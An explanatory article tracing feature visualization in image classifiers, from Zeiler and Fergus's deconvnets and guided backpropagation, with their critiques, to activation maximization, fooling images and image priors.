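# Feature visualization and the unexpected features it revealed, from deconvolutional networks to CLIP's multimodal neurons

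## Learned features and why they had to be discovered

Feature visualization is a set of methods for making images that show what the individual parts of a neural network respond to. Researchers have worked on these methods since 2009, mostly with networks that classify photographs, and have found detectors that nobody designed. Some units respond to faces, others to printed text, and others to curves at a particular angle. In CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions, the same unit can respond to a photograph of a subject, a drawing of it and its written name.

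The people who build an image network have to discover what is in it because of how it turns pixels into an answer and how little its training specifies.

### From pixels to class scores

A color photograph enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The first layer applies a set of filters to this grid, each a small block of numbers called weights. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition competition in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each is 11 pixels high, 11 pixels wide and 3 colors deep, which makes 363 weights per filter. To apply a filter, the network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. It then moves the filter a few pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image, an operation called convolution.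 The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, and low or negative where it does not.

Each filter produces its own grid of sums, called a channel, which maps where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers usually use "unit" or "neuron" to mean one channel at a given position in a convolutional network. Because the same weights apply everywhere, all the positions in a channel detect the same thing in different places. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, wrote software that displays the channels of a network nearly identical to AlexNet as small grayscale pictures, which change live as a user moves in front of a webcam. The fifth layer of that network has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, and one of them shows a bright spot wherever there is a face.

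The convolution's output then passes through a rectifier, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the unit "fires" when its activation is above zero. The rectifier makes depth worthwhile, because a stack of convolutions with nothing between them would only compute a weighted sum of the pixels, which a single layer could also do. Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood of a channel, say 3 by 3 positions. Pooling shrinks the map and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in the image.

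The next layer repeats the procedure on the output of the first, except that its filters run across channels instead of colors. In the network from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 96 channels of 55 by 55 positions after the first layer and 256 channels of 6 by 6 after the fifth. The maps get coarser, but each unit depends on a larger region of the image, called its receptive field. A 3-by-3 filter applied to the output of another 3-by-3 filter draws on 5 by 5 pixels, and pooling makes the receptive field grow faster.

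The last layers combine all of this into one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If class k has score z_k, its probability is p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all classes.

### What training specifies

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out as arbitrary small numbers, and the first answers are worthless. Training measures how bad each answer is with a loss, which for an image of true class y is L = −log p_y. The loss is zero when the network gives the right class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. Gradient descent then moves every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

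w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the layers, starting at the output and working back. Zeiler and Fergus updated the weights after each batch of 128 images, with a learning rate that began at 0.01. They went through their training set 70 times, which took around 12 days on one graphics card.

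A wedding photograph in the training set is labeled with the single word "groom". The label specifies the correct output, but neither it nor anything else in the training procedure specifies what a channel in the fifth layer should detect. Gradient descent changes a weight in the middle of the network only because the change would have made "groom" a little more probable. If a face detector helps with that, gradient descent will tend to produce one. It would just as readily produce a detector for lapels, or for a texture that has no name, if that lowered the loss by as much.

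A class label does not fully determine what a network learns about that class. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of dumbbells from one of Google's networks, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm holding it.

### ImageNet and InceptionV1

Much of this research concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. "Trained on ImageNet" normally refers to the part used in an annual competition from 2012 on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this part has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers on Amazon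 Mechanical Turk voted on whether each one showed the intended object. Each image has exactly one label, even if it also shows other objects.

The choice of classes is lopsided. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds in all, while *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives 118 and lists only three classes of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. There is no class for faces, but *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports at least one face in 243,198 images, or 17% of the training, validation and test images together.

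Researchers have examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, more closely than any other network. A team led by Google won the competition with it in 2014. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its 22 layers with weights, 18 of which are inside nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters side by side, along with a pooling branch, and stacks all the resulting channels. Researchers name the modules by position, from mixed3a and mixed3b up to mixed5b. The nine modules output 5,488 channels in total, so studying the network unit by unit takes a lot of work.

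The receptive field's growth follows from the published filter sizes. It is 7 pixels across in the first layer, up to 59 after the first module and up to 91 after the second, and by the fourth module it can exceed the image's 224-pixel width. Detectors for small local patterns therefore have to come earlier in the network than a detector for a whole animal.

Szegedy and colleagues' network was accurate enough to be worth studying. In the competition, they averaged the predictions of seven versions over many crops of each image, and the correct class was missing from the top five guesses 6.67% of the time. A single version using one crop missed it 10.07% of the time. During training, they also attached two small classifiers to modules in the middle of the network to strengthen the gradient there. These classifiers were trained on the same 1,000 classes as the final output, so they didn't specify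 what any individual unit should detect.

### Why only the first layer is easy to see

The obvious way to find out what a unit detects is to look at its weights, and this works for the first layer. A first-layer filter multiplies pixels directly, and its three slices line up with red, green and blue, so anyone can display it as a tiny color picture. In AlexNet, these pictures show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colors, according to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

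The method fails one layer up, where a filter multiplies the outputs of other filters. There are far too many of these outputs to show as colors. The first module of InceptionV1, for example, receives 192 channels. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reading a compiled computer program, where the reader can inspect every number but does not know what the variables stand for. A large positive weight from one unit to another means that the earlier unit excites the later one, but this is informative only if the reader already knows what the earlier unit detects.

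Multiplying the layers together can't reliably express a deep unit's weights in terms of something closer to the pixels, because the set of units that the rectifier holds at zero changes from image to image. Voss and colleagues describe an example in InceptionV1, where certain units detect the boundary of an object by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. Fine texture at a given spot excites such a unit when the change runs in one direction and inhibits it when the change runs in the other. When the layers are multiplied together, the two effects cancel, and the unit appears not to depend on fine texture at all.

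Researchers therefore have to study deep units indirectly. They can feed the network images and see which ones activate a unit, trace the activation back to the pixels, or construct an image that activates the unit.

### What counts as unexpected

Surprise depends on what someone expected, and the features in these networks have surprised researchers for different reasons.

Some learned features match no label. Yosinski and colleagues found detectors for faces and for text, though neither is among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their face channel responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, despite changes in size, pose or lighting. They explain such detectors as "useful partial information" for the final decision. This is plausible because, according to *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, people appear often in photographs of clothing and musical instruments and seldom in those of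 birds and insects. A face in the picture therefore makes some classes more likely than others. In hindsight, it makes sense for the network to have a face detector, though nobody designed one.

Other features, such as high-low frequency detectors, were new to the researchers themselves. Curve detectors were not, since scientists had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) recounts. A high-low frequency detector fires when fine detail fills one side of its receptive field and smooth, slowly varying shades fill the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *Zoom In* that these units confused them at first. They then worked out that the units probably help detect the edges of objects, where a sharp foreground meets an out-of-focus background. They saw similar units in three other well-known classifiers, including AlexNet, though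 they call their evidence across networks anecdotal. Calling the feature "unexpected" describes the observers as much as the network, since somebody who had thought harder about camera focus might have predicted it.

Finally, a feature can be more abstract than the task seemed to require. InceptionV1 has to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds, so its dog-head detectors are unsurprising, but the way it builds them is surprising. Olah and colleagues found that through three layers it has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, and only afterward combines them into units that respond to both. A unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler. The units in CLIP that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing are a more striking example. But judgments about what a task requires are uncertain,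 and with so many breeds to separate, the simpler unit might have reduced accuracy more than one would guess.

### Kinds of evidence

Not everyone accepts that these detectors are what they appear to be. Olah and colleagues describe a divided field, in which some researchers treat meaningful units as an almost trivial fact while others suspect that networks respond mainly to texture and that the famous examples are misreadings. A single suggestive picture will not settle that, and researchers have approached the question from several sides:

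- Projection uses a "deconvnet", a network run in reverse, to show which pixels of a real photograph caused a unit to fire.
- In image synthesis, a program changes an image step by step until a chosen unit's activation is as high as possible. Later versions gave sharper pictures, separated the several meanings one unit can have, and mapped whole layers.
- Experiments with human participants measure whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit responds to. Experiments on deliberately altered networks show whether the images can mislead.
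- Researchers have counted how many units match a human concept, and have switched units off (ablation) to see what the network then does worse.
- One family of units, the curve detectors of InceptionV1, went through seven separate tests.
- Inspection of CLIP turned up the units that respond to one subject in several forms.
- Some features belong to no single neuron, and finding them means analyzing combinations of neurons.
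- Attacks put the findings to use: written words placed in an image can make CLIP classify the image by the words.
- Recordings from human and animal brains allow a comparison between artificial units and living neurons.

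## Projecting a unit's response back to pixels with a deconvnet

A deconvnet traces a single activation back through the network to the pixels that caused it. Zeiler and Fergus took the idea from Zeiler's earlier work, which used deconvnets to learn features from unlabeled images. In their 2013 paper, the deconvnet runs an already trained classifier backward using the classifier's own filters, and does no learning itself.

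### Running the network in reverse

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network receives a photograph and computes the activations of every layer. The researchers then choose one activation to explain, set all the others in its layer to zero and send the result down toward the pixels. At each layer on the way, the deconvnet carries out three operations:

1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that won the max pooling on the way up.
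2. Rectifying replaces negative values with zero, because the activations that the deconvnet is meant to reconstruct are never negative.
3. Filtering applies the layer's filters in transposed form, which spreads each value over the inputs that the filter had combined.

Unpooling needs extra information because max pooling discards most of its input. Suppose a 2-by-2 region of a channel has activations 1 and 5 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. Max pooling passes on only the 5, without its position. The program therefore stores the position, top right, in a "switch" during the forward pass. If the deconvnet later passes a value of 4 back to this region, unpooling puts the 4 at the top right and zeros in the other three places. The switch doesn't store any of the activations. In another photograph, the largest activation might be at the bottom left, and the 4 would go there instead.

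A filter with three weights, 2, −1 and 3, shows how the filtering step works. On the way up, the filter multiplies three neighboring inputs by these weights and adds the products into one number. On the way down, the deconvnet multiplies a value of 4 by the same weights and adds the results, 8, −4 and 12, to the three input positions. At the next layer down, rectifying turns the −4 into zero. For real filters, the program achieves the same effect by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally, then convolving as usual.

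The resulting image looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which some structures stand out and others have faded. Zeiler and Fergus interpret the strength of each structure as its contribution to the activation. Because the switches come from one photograph, the image explains the unit's response only to that photograph.

### What the projections showed

To get closer to a general description, Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for the nine that most strongly activated a given channel. They projected each activation separately and printed the projections next to the matching patches of the photographs. The channel may detect whatever the nine have in common, and their differences indicate how much the input can vary and still activate it strongly.

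The channels became more specific with depth. In layer 2 they responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colors. Layer 3 had channels for textures such as mesh, and one for printed text. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and for birds' legs. In layer 5 the projections showed entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. The projections of dogs exaggerated the eyes and noses.

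In the projections for one channel in layer 5, the grass in the background stood out. The channel's nine photo patches had seemed to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground were all different. The labels don't require a feature for the background, although grass presumably helps to narrow down what might be standing on it.

Zeiler and Fergus also projected the strongest activation of various channels at several points during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

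The most practical result was an improvement to AlexNet's design. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and projections from its second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely. AlexNet moves its first-layer filters 4 pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus cut this stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the aliasing disappeared. The correct class was missing from the new network's top five guesses for 16.5% of the validation images, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet.

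That gain was measured by counting wrong answers, so it is real whether or not the projections are faithful. The changes to the filters and stride may not account for all of it, because the new network also had full connections between channels in layers 3 to 5. AlexNet had left some of those connections out to split the work between two graphics cards.

### Three ways back through a rectifier

A few weeks later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a deconvnet performs nearly the same computation as backpropagation. Backpropagation can compute the slope of an activation or class score with respect to each pixel, as well as each weight. A saliency map is a picture of how strongly the activation or score depends on each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter it most.

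Like a deconvnet, backpropagation applies the flipped filter at a convolution and follows the switch at max pooling. The methods differ only at the rectifier. Let x be the rectifier's input in the forward pass and r the value that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. Backpropagation passes r on only if x is above zero, since a rectifier that output zero had no influence on the result. The deconvnet passes r on only if r is above zero, regardless of x.

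*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules into "guided backpropagation", which passes r on only if both numbers are above zero. The table applies all three rules to four made-up units.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number entering the rectifier on the way up (x) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Number arriving from above on the way down (r) | 5 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
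| Passed on by plain backpropagation | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B output zero for this photograph, so it can't have contributed to the activation under study, yet the deconvnet still passes its signal of 2 back toward the pixels. Unit C was active and lowered that activation. Plain backpropagation keeps this negative evidence, while the other two methods discard it. Only plain backpropagation computes a true slope, and the other two methods are modifications that people adopted largely because the pictures look better.

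Guided backpropagation gives crisp outlines, which look better than saliency maps, which tend to be noisy clouds of dots. Springenberg and colleagues needed the new rule because their classifier had no max pooling, which leaves a deconvnet without switches. The deconvnet still produced clear patterns in the lowest layers, but no recognizable structure in higher ones. They argued that a high-level unit responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single picture can represent it, and the method has to take the arrangement from a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation takes it from the record of which units fired. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, still lists relatively high-resolution heatmaps as the main strength of both deconvnets and guided backpropagation.

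### How much of the picture comes from the unit

If so much of the picture comes from the photograph, the chosen unit might contribute very little. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They ran one photograph through AlexNet, kept the switches and the record of active rectifiers fixed, and changed only the starting point of the backward pass. They started from the most active unit, then another unit chosen at random, then a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially for the deepest layers.

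Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that these pictures characterize individual units poorly. Much of what a researcher learns about a unit comes from finding the photograph that excites it most, before any projection begins. They also noticed that their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than those published in 2013. They suspected that the difference came from the customized version of AlexNet used for the 2013 pictures, but could not get a copy to check.

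Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether the projections at least pick out the main object, by using them to separate foreground from background in 4,276 photographs with known outlines. A standard segmentation program classified 82.8% of pixels correctly when it started from AlexNet's saliency maps and 75.9% when it started from deconvnet projections. The projections did worse than a single blob used for every photograph, which gave 79.0%.

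In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why this happens. They began with an untrained network consisting of one layer of random filters, a rectifier, and a layer of random weights leading to the class scores. A faithful picture of what such a network detects should be noise. They proved that guided backpropagation instead returns approximately the input image, for any class, if there are enough filters.

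Guided backpropagation reproduces the image because, at each patch, it adds up the filters that fired there and have positive weights to the class score. A random filter fires only if it resembles the patch at least slightly. When many such filters are added, their random differences average out and the patch itself remains. Plain backpropagation also includes the filters with negative weights, and the positive and negative terms cancel, leaving noise.

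A deconvnet applied to the same network also gives noise, because its sum includes filters that didn't fire. With max pooling, the deconvnet selects much the same filters as guided backpropagation, because the switches send the signal to the position with the largest value in each pooling region, and that position has nearly always fired. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to a random network with 256 filters, the deconvnet produced a recognizable cat instead of noise. The match is imperfect because pooling can discard positions that fired or keep one that didn't, and they suggest that this causes the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

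In a trained VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, the recovery is only partial because the convolutional filters block some patches, such as those without edges. The learned weights therefore affect the picture, but mostly in the same way for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The saliency maps differed far more between classes than the deconvnet or guided backpropagation pictures did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same.

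These experiments concern class scores, and the argument for trained networks relies on layers in which every unit depends on the whole image. Zeiler and Fergus mostly projected channels in convolutional layers, where a unit depends on a limited region, so the test by Mahendran and Vedaldi is closer to what they did. The two critical papers agree about the deconvnet but disagree about saliency maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that these also hardly depend on the chosen unit, but the measurements on 10,000 photographs are evidence against that finding.

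A third criticism is that a picture may not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the learned weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. A method that explains the network should give a different picture once the learned weights are gone. Saliency maps changed, but guided backpropagation pictures did not, even after the last stage.

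In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images so that a network could only memorize them. When a network was trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken the picture for a sensible explanation. They point out that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, produces very similar pictures.

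Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, but it would probably do badly too. Like guided backpropagation, it drops negative signals during the backward pass, which Nie and colleagues identify as a main cause of the problem. Later work has qualified the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods using unmodified gradients respond to randomized weights, but found that the behavior depends on how the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the comparison, and describes tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. Insensitivity to weights may therefore be less universal than the 2018 results suggest, though neither paper shows that the deconvnet can distinguish one unit from another.

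### Evidence that doesn't depend on the projection

The criticism does not apply to some of the 2013 experiments, because they involve no backward pass. In the occlusion test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across a photograph and ran the network for each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

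They published three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's best guess became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The third photograph showed several objects, including people and a dog. The strongest channel responded to the faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

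The last two examples are direct evidence that the network learned features it was not explicitly trained to detect. In one photograph a text channel was the most active in its layer, and in the other a face channel was. The examples also show that a channel can respond strongly to something that matters little for the classification, since the classifier uses many channels at once.

The occlusion test confirms which region of the image activates a channel, but it gives little evidence about whether the details that stand out in the projection, such as a dog's eyes and nose, are the ones that excite the channel. Zeiler and Fergus argued that the test validates their other projections, because activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that the projection showed. But a projection starts from an activation at a known position and can only reach pixels inside that unit's receptive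 field, so it would show roughly the right region even with random weights.

The gray square has its own weakness, because it adds edges that the network may react to. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found that the square's color affects which regions appear important, so their software also offers a patch of random pixels.

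Another experiment asked whether the network treats the same part of a face alike in different photographs, which nothing in its design requires. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs and masked the same part, say the left eye, in each. For every photograph they calculated how the mask changed the activations in a layer:

ε = x − x̃

Here x is the list of activations for the original photograph and x̃ is the list for the masked one. The score is the number of times the signs of the entries in ε differ between pairs of dogs. A low score means hiding the part had a similar effect on all the dogs.

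| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes and nose score between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random parts, which suggests that the network represents parts such as "left eye" or "nose" consistently across dogs, at least to some extent. The difference nearly disappears at layer 7, perhaps because the upper layers mainly distinguish breeds. The evidence is weak because it comes from only five dogs, and it is especially weak for the nose, where the margins of error overlap with those for random parts.

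The evidence for two of the unexpected features from 2013, the face and text channels, is therefore strong. The occlusion test supports them without any projection, and Yosinski and colleagues found such channels again in a similar network by watching its activations live. The grass channel is a plausible guess. The photographs alone didn't suggest grass, so the interpretation depends on the projections, which tend to reproduce fine edges, and grass is full of them. Covering first the grass and then the objects in the nine photographs would settle the question, but Zeiler and Fergus report no such test for this channel.

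The progression from corners to whole objects is better supported, because it also appears in the top nine photographs, and finding those takes only forward passes. But nine photographs out of 50,000 show only what activates a channel most strongly. In the network Yosinski and colleagues examined, the top nine images for one layer-5 channel all suggested that it responded to dog faces. When they gave the network a photograph of a cat on a flowered blanket, the same channel also responded to the flowers. Neither the nine images nor their projections contained flowers, though traces of flowers appeared in images the researchers had synthesized to activate the channel.

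## Synthesizing images that excite a unit, from activation maximization to DeepDream

Traces of flowers could appear in the synthesized images because synthesis doesn't depend on a set of photographs. The program starts from random noise or a blank image. In its general form this procedure, activation maximization, looks for the image

x* = argmax_x [a_i(x) − R(x)]

Here a_i(x) is the activation of unit i for the image x, and R(x) is a penalty for images that are unnatural in some specified way, such as having extreme pixel values. "Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest. The program climbs toward it by repeating a small step:

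x ← x + η · ∂(a_i − R)/∂x

Like training, activation maximization uses backpropagation to compute gradients, but it changes the image's pixels to raise an activation instead of changing the network's weights to lower the loss.

### The first synthesized patterns

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method activation maximization. They wanted an alternative to collecting the real images that activate a unit most, because it is hard to know how many images to keep, how to combine them and which part of each matters.

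They fixed the image's norm instead of using a penalty. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, which roughly measures contrast. Without this limit, the program could raise many activations just by increasing the contrast.

The method can be checked on the first layer, where the image that most excites a unit is a scaled copy of its filter. For example, if a filter has only two weights, 3 and 4, the best input with a norm of 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

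Erhan and colleagues applied the method to small networks trained without labels, some on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. They started from random pixels, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training data after each step, and stopped when the activation was barely rising. In the third layer, the images for some units of the digit networks looked like incomplete digits, and those for some units of the photograph networks showed corners.

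A deep unit's activation can have many separate peaks, so different starting points might have led to different pictures. To the researchers' surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also gave each unit's pattern to the other units, and it mostly excited the unit it came from. When they enlarged the photograph patches to 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to similar patterns. They doubted that one simple picture could represent a high-level unit in a network for larger images.

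### Face and cat detectors learned without labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used synthesis on a much larger network. Their training set had 10 million frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video, and no labels. The network was an autoencoder, which learns by trying to reproduce its own input. It had three stages, each of which filtered its input, pooled the results and evened out their contrast. Training minimized the sum of two terms for each stage:

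Σ ‖reconstruction − input‖² + λ Σ (size of each pooled response)

The first term keeps information about the input, and the second favors descriptions in which few pooling units respond strongly. Unlike a convolutional network, this one had separate weights for every position in the image, a billion in all. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

Le and colleagues looked for a face detector by running the network on 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, classified an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the most accurate one. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies.

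| Test | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, untrained network | Best simple filter | Best neuron, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% |

The simple filters were 100,000 patches cut from the training images, each compared directly with the test images. Le and colleagues chose the best neuron on the same images they used to score it, which inflates its result, but the results in the two middle columns are inflated in the same way. Training therefore produced neurons sensitive to all three subjects. The cat neuron, the best known of them, is still a weak detector. It was wrong on a quarter of the images, while a program that always answered "no" would have been wrong on about a third.

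They then synthesized the input with a norm of 1 that most excited each neuron, and the images showed a human face, a cat's face and a human body. They also retrained the network without the frames in which a standard program had found a face. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter, so the original neuron had learned to detect faces from those in the videos.

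Yosinski and colleagues say their classifier learned a face detector because it helps to tell classes apart. The face neuron in this network must have another explanation, because the network had no classes to tell apart. Faces were not especially common in its training data either, since the standard program found them in less than 3% of randomly sampled patches. Presumably a neuron for faces helped the network represent the frames compactly.

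### Pictures of whole classes

Simonyan and colleagues brought activation maximization to networks trained on ImageNet. They chose units in the final layer, whose meaning the labels fix in advance, and looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c is the score of class c, and λ is the weight of the penalty on large pixel values. The optimization started from an image of zeros, which for this network represented the average training image.

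S_c is the score before softmax turns it into a probability. A program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. If "goose" and "ostrich" both have a score of 5 and all other classes are negligible, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the score for "ostrich" to 0 raises the probability of "goose" to 99.3%, although the image looks no more like a goose than before. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing the probability, the pictures were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same in *Feature Visualization*, but they suggest that softmax may also make the optimization harder.

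The class images contained recognizable pieces, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. The pieces appeared several times in one image and rarely formed a whole animal or object.

### Why the climb ends in noise

With a weaker penalty, or none, even the pieces tend to disappear. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the synthesis but maximized the probability of a class. AlexNet classified the resulting images with 99.99% confidence, but people mostly could not recognize them.

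They also produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which does not use slopes. The program kept the best image so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and used the altered version to replace the best image of any class for which it scored higher.

When the program altered pixels independently, the images looked like television static. Their median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. In another version, a small formula-like network computed each pixel's color from its position, a method that favors symmetry and repetition. Its images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

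The regular images contained features of their target classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Erasing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the network's confidence slightly, which suggests that the network added up local evidence and relied little on overall arrangement. A different network, AlexNet, gave 20.7% of the images evolved for InceptionV1 the same label that InceptionV1 did, far more than expected by chance among 1,000 classes.

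Nguyen and colleagues think the cause is that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y|x), but not p(x), how likely the image is to occur at all. Training penalizes only mistakes on the training photographs, but the boundaries between classes divide up the entire space of possible images, almost all of which show nothing recognizable. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region while being far from any photograph.

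They tried to correct this by adding a class for fooling images and retraining the network. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On handwritten digits, the program still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining, usually with a median confidence above 97%. A network can learn to reject one style of unnatural image without learning what natural images look like.

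This explains why unnatural images can score highly, but not why the noise is usually so fine-grained. Part of the reason is that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in activation. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 color values. If each value moves by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction raises the activation, and each change adds 0.001 on average, the activation rises by about 155. Nobody would notice the difference in the image, and the pattern of changes need not resemble anything.

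Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why the slopes are especially large for fine detail. In networks like AlexNet, the first-layer filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the finest edges. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds equally therefore needs weights about 17 times as large for the fine ones. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it passes a much larger slope to the filters for fine detail. *Feature Visualization* points to another source of fine detail, the pooling layers and the filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the slopes.

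Changing pixels directly still usually produces noise with newer networks, according to Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They avoid this by building the image from waves.

### Priors that make the images readable

A prior is an assumption about what images normally look like, and researchers use priors to steer the climb away from noise. Yosinski and colleagues didn't subtract a penalty. They took a step uphill and then applied a correction r to the whole image:

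x ← r(x + η · ∂a_i/∂x)

They combined four corrections:

- Decay multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below 1, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Blurring removes fine detail before it can build up.
- A third correction sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, so that the background stays empty.
- The last one sets to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation. To estimate a pixel's contribution, the program multiplies its three color values by their slopes, adds the products and ignores the sign.

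A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels, known as total variation, has much the same effect as blurring. Both also suppress sharp edges that belong to a feature.

Jitter instead shifts the image by a few pixels in a random direction before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after a small shift can build up. Suppose a fine filter has the weights + − + − + − + −, where each sign stands for 1 or −1, and a coarse filter has + + + + − − − −. An image row that exactly matches either filter gives a response of 8. If the row shifts by one pixel and wraps around at the end, the fine filter's response drops to −8, while the coarse filter's drops only to 4. Averaged over the two positions, the response is 0 for the fine pattern and 6 for the coarse one.

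Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings for their corrections and kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles. Their favorite used a very slight decay and a blur every fourth step. From sets of these images, they could nearly always guess which class a final-layer unit stood for. In the beetle images, the parts fitted together over more than 100 pixels.

They chose the settings by eye, so it is not surprising that the pictures look recognizable. But they used the same settings for all the units, and neither blur nor decay could put a face in one picture and fur in another, so those differences must come from the network.

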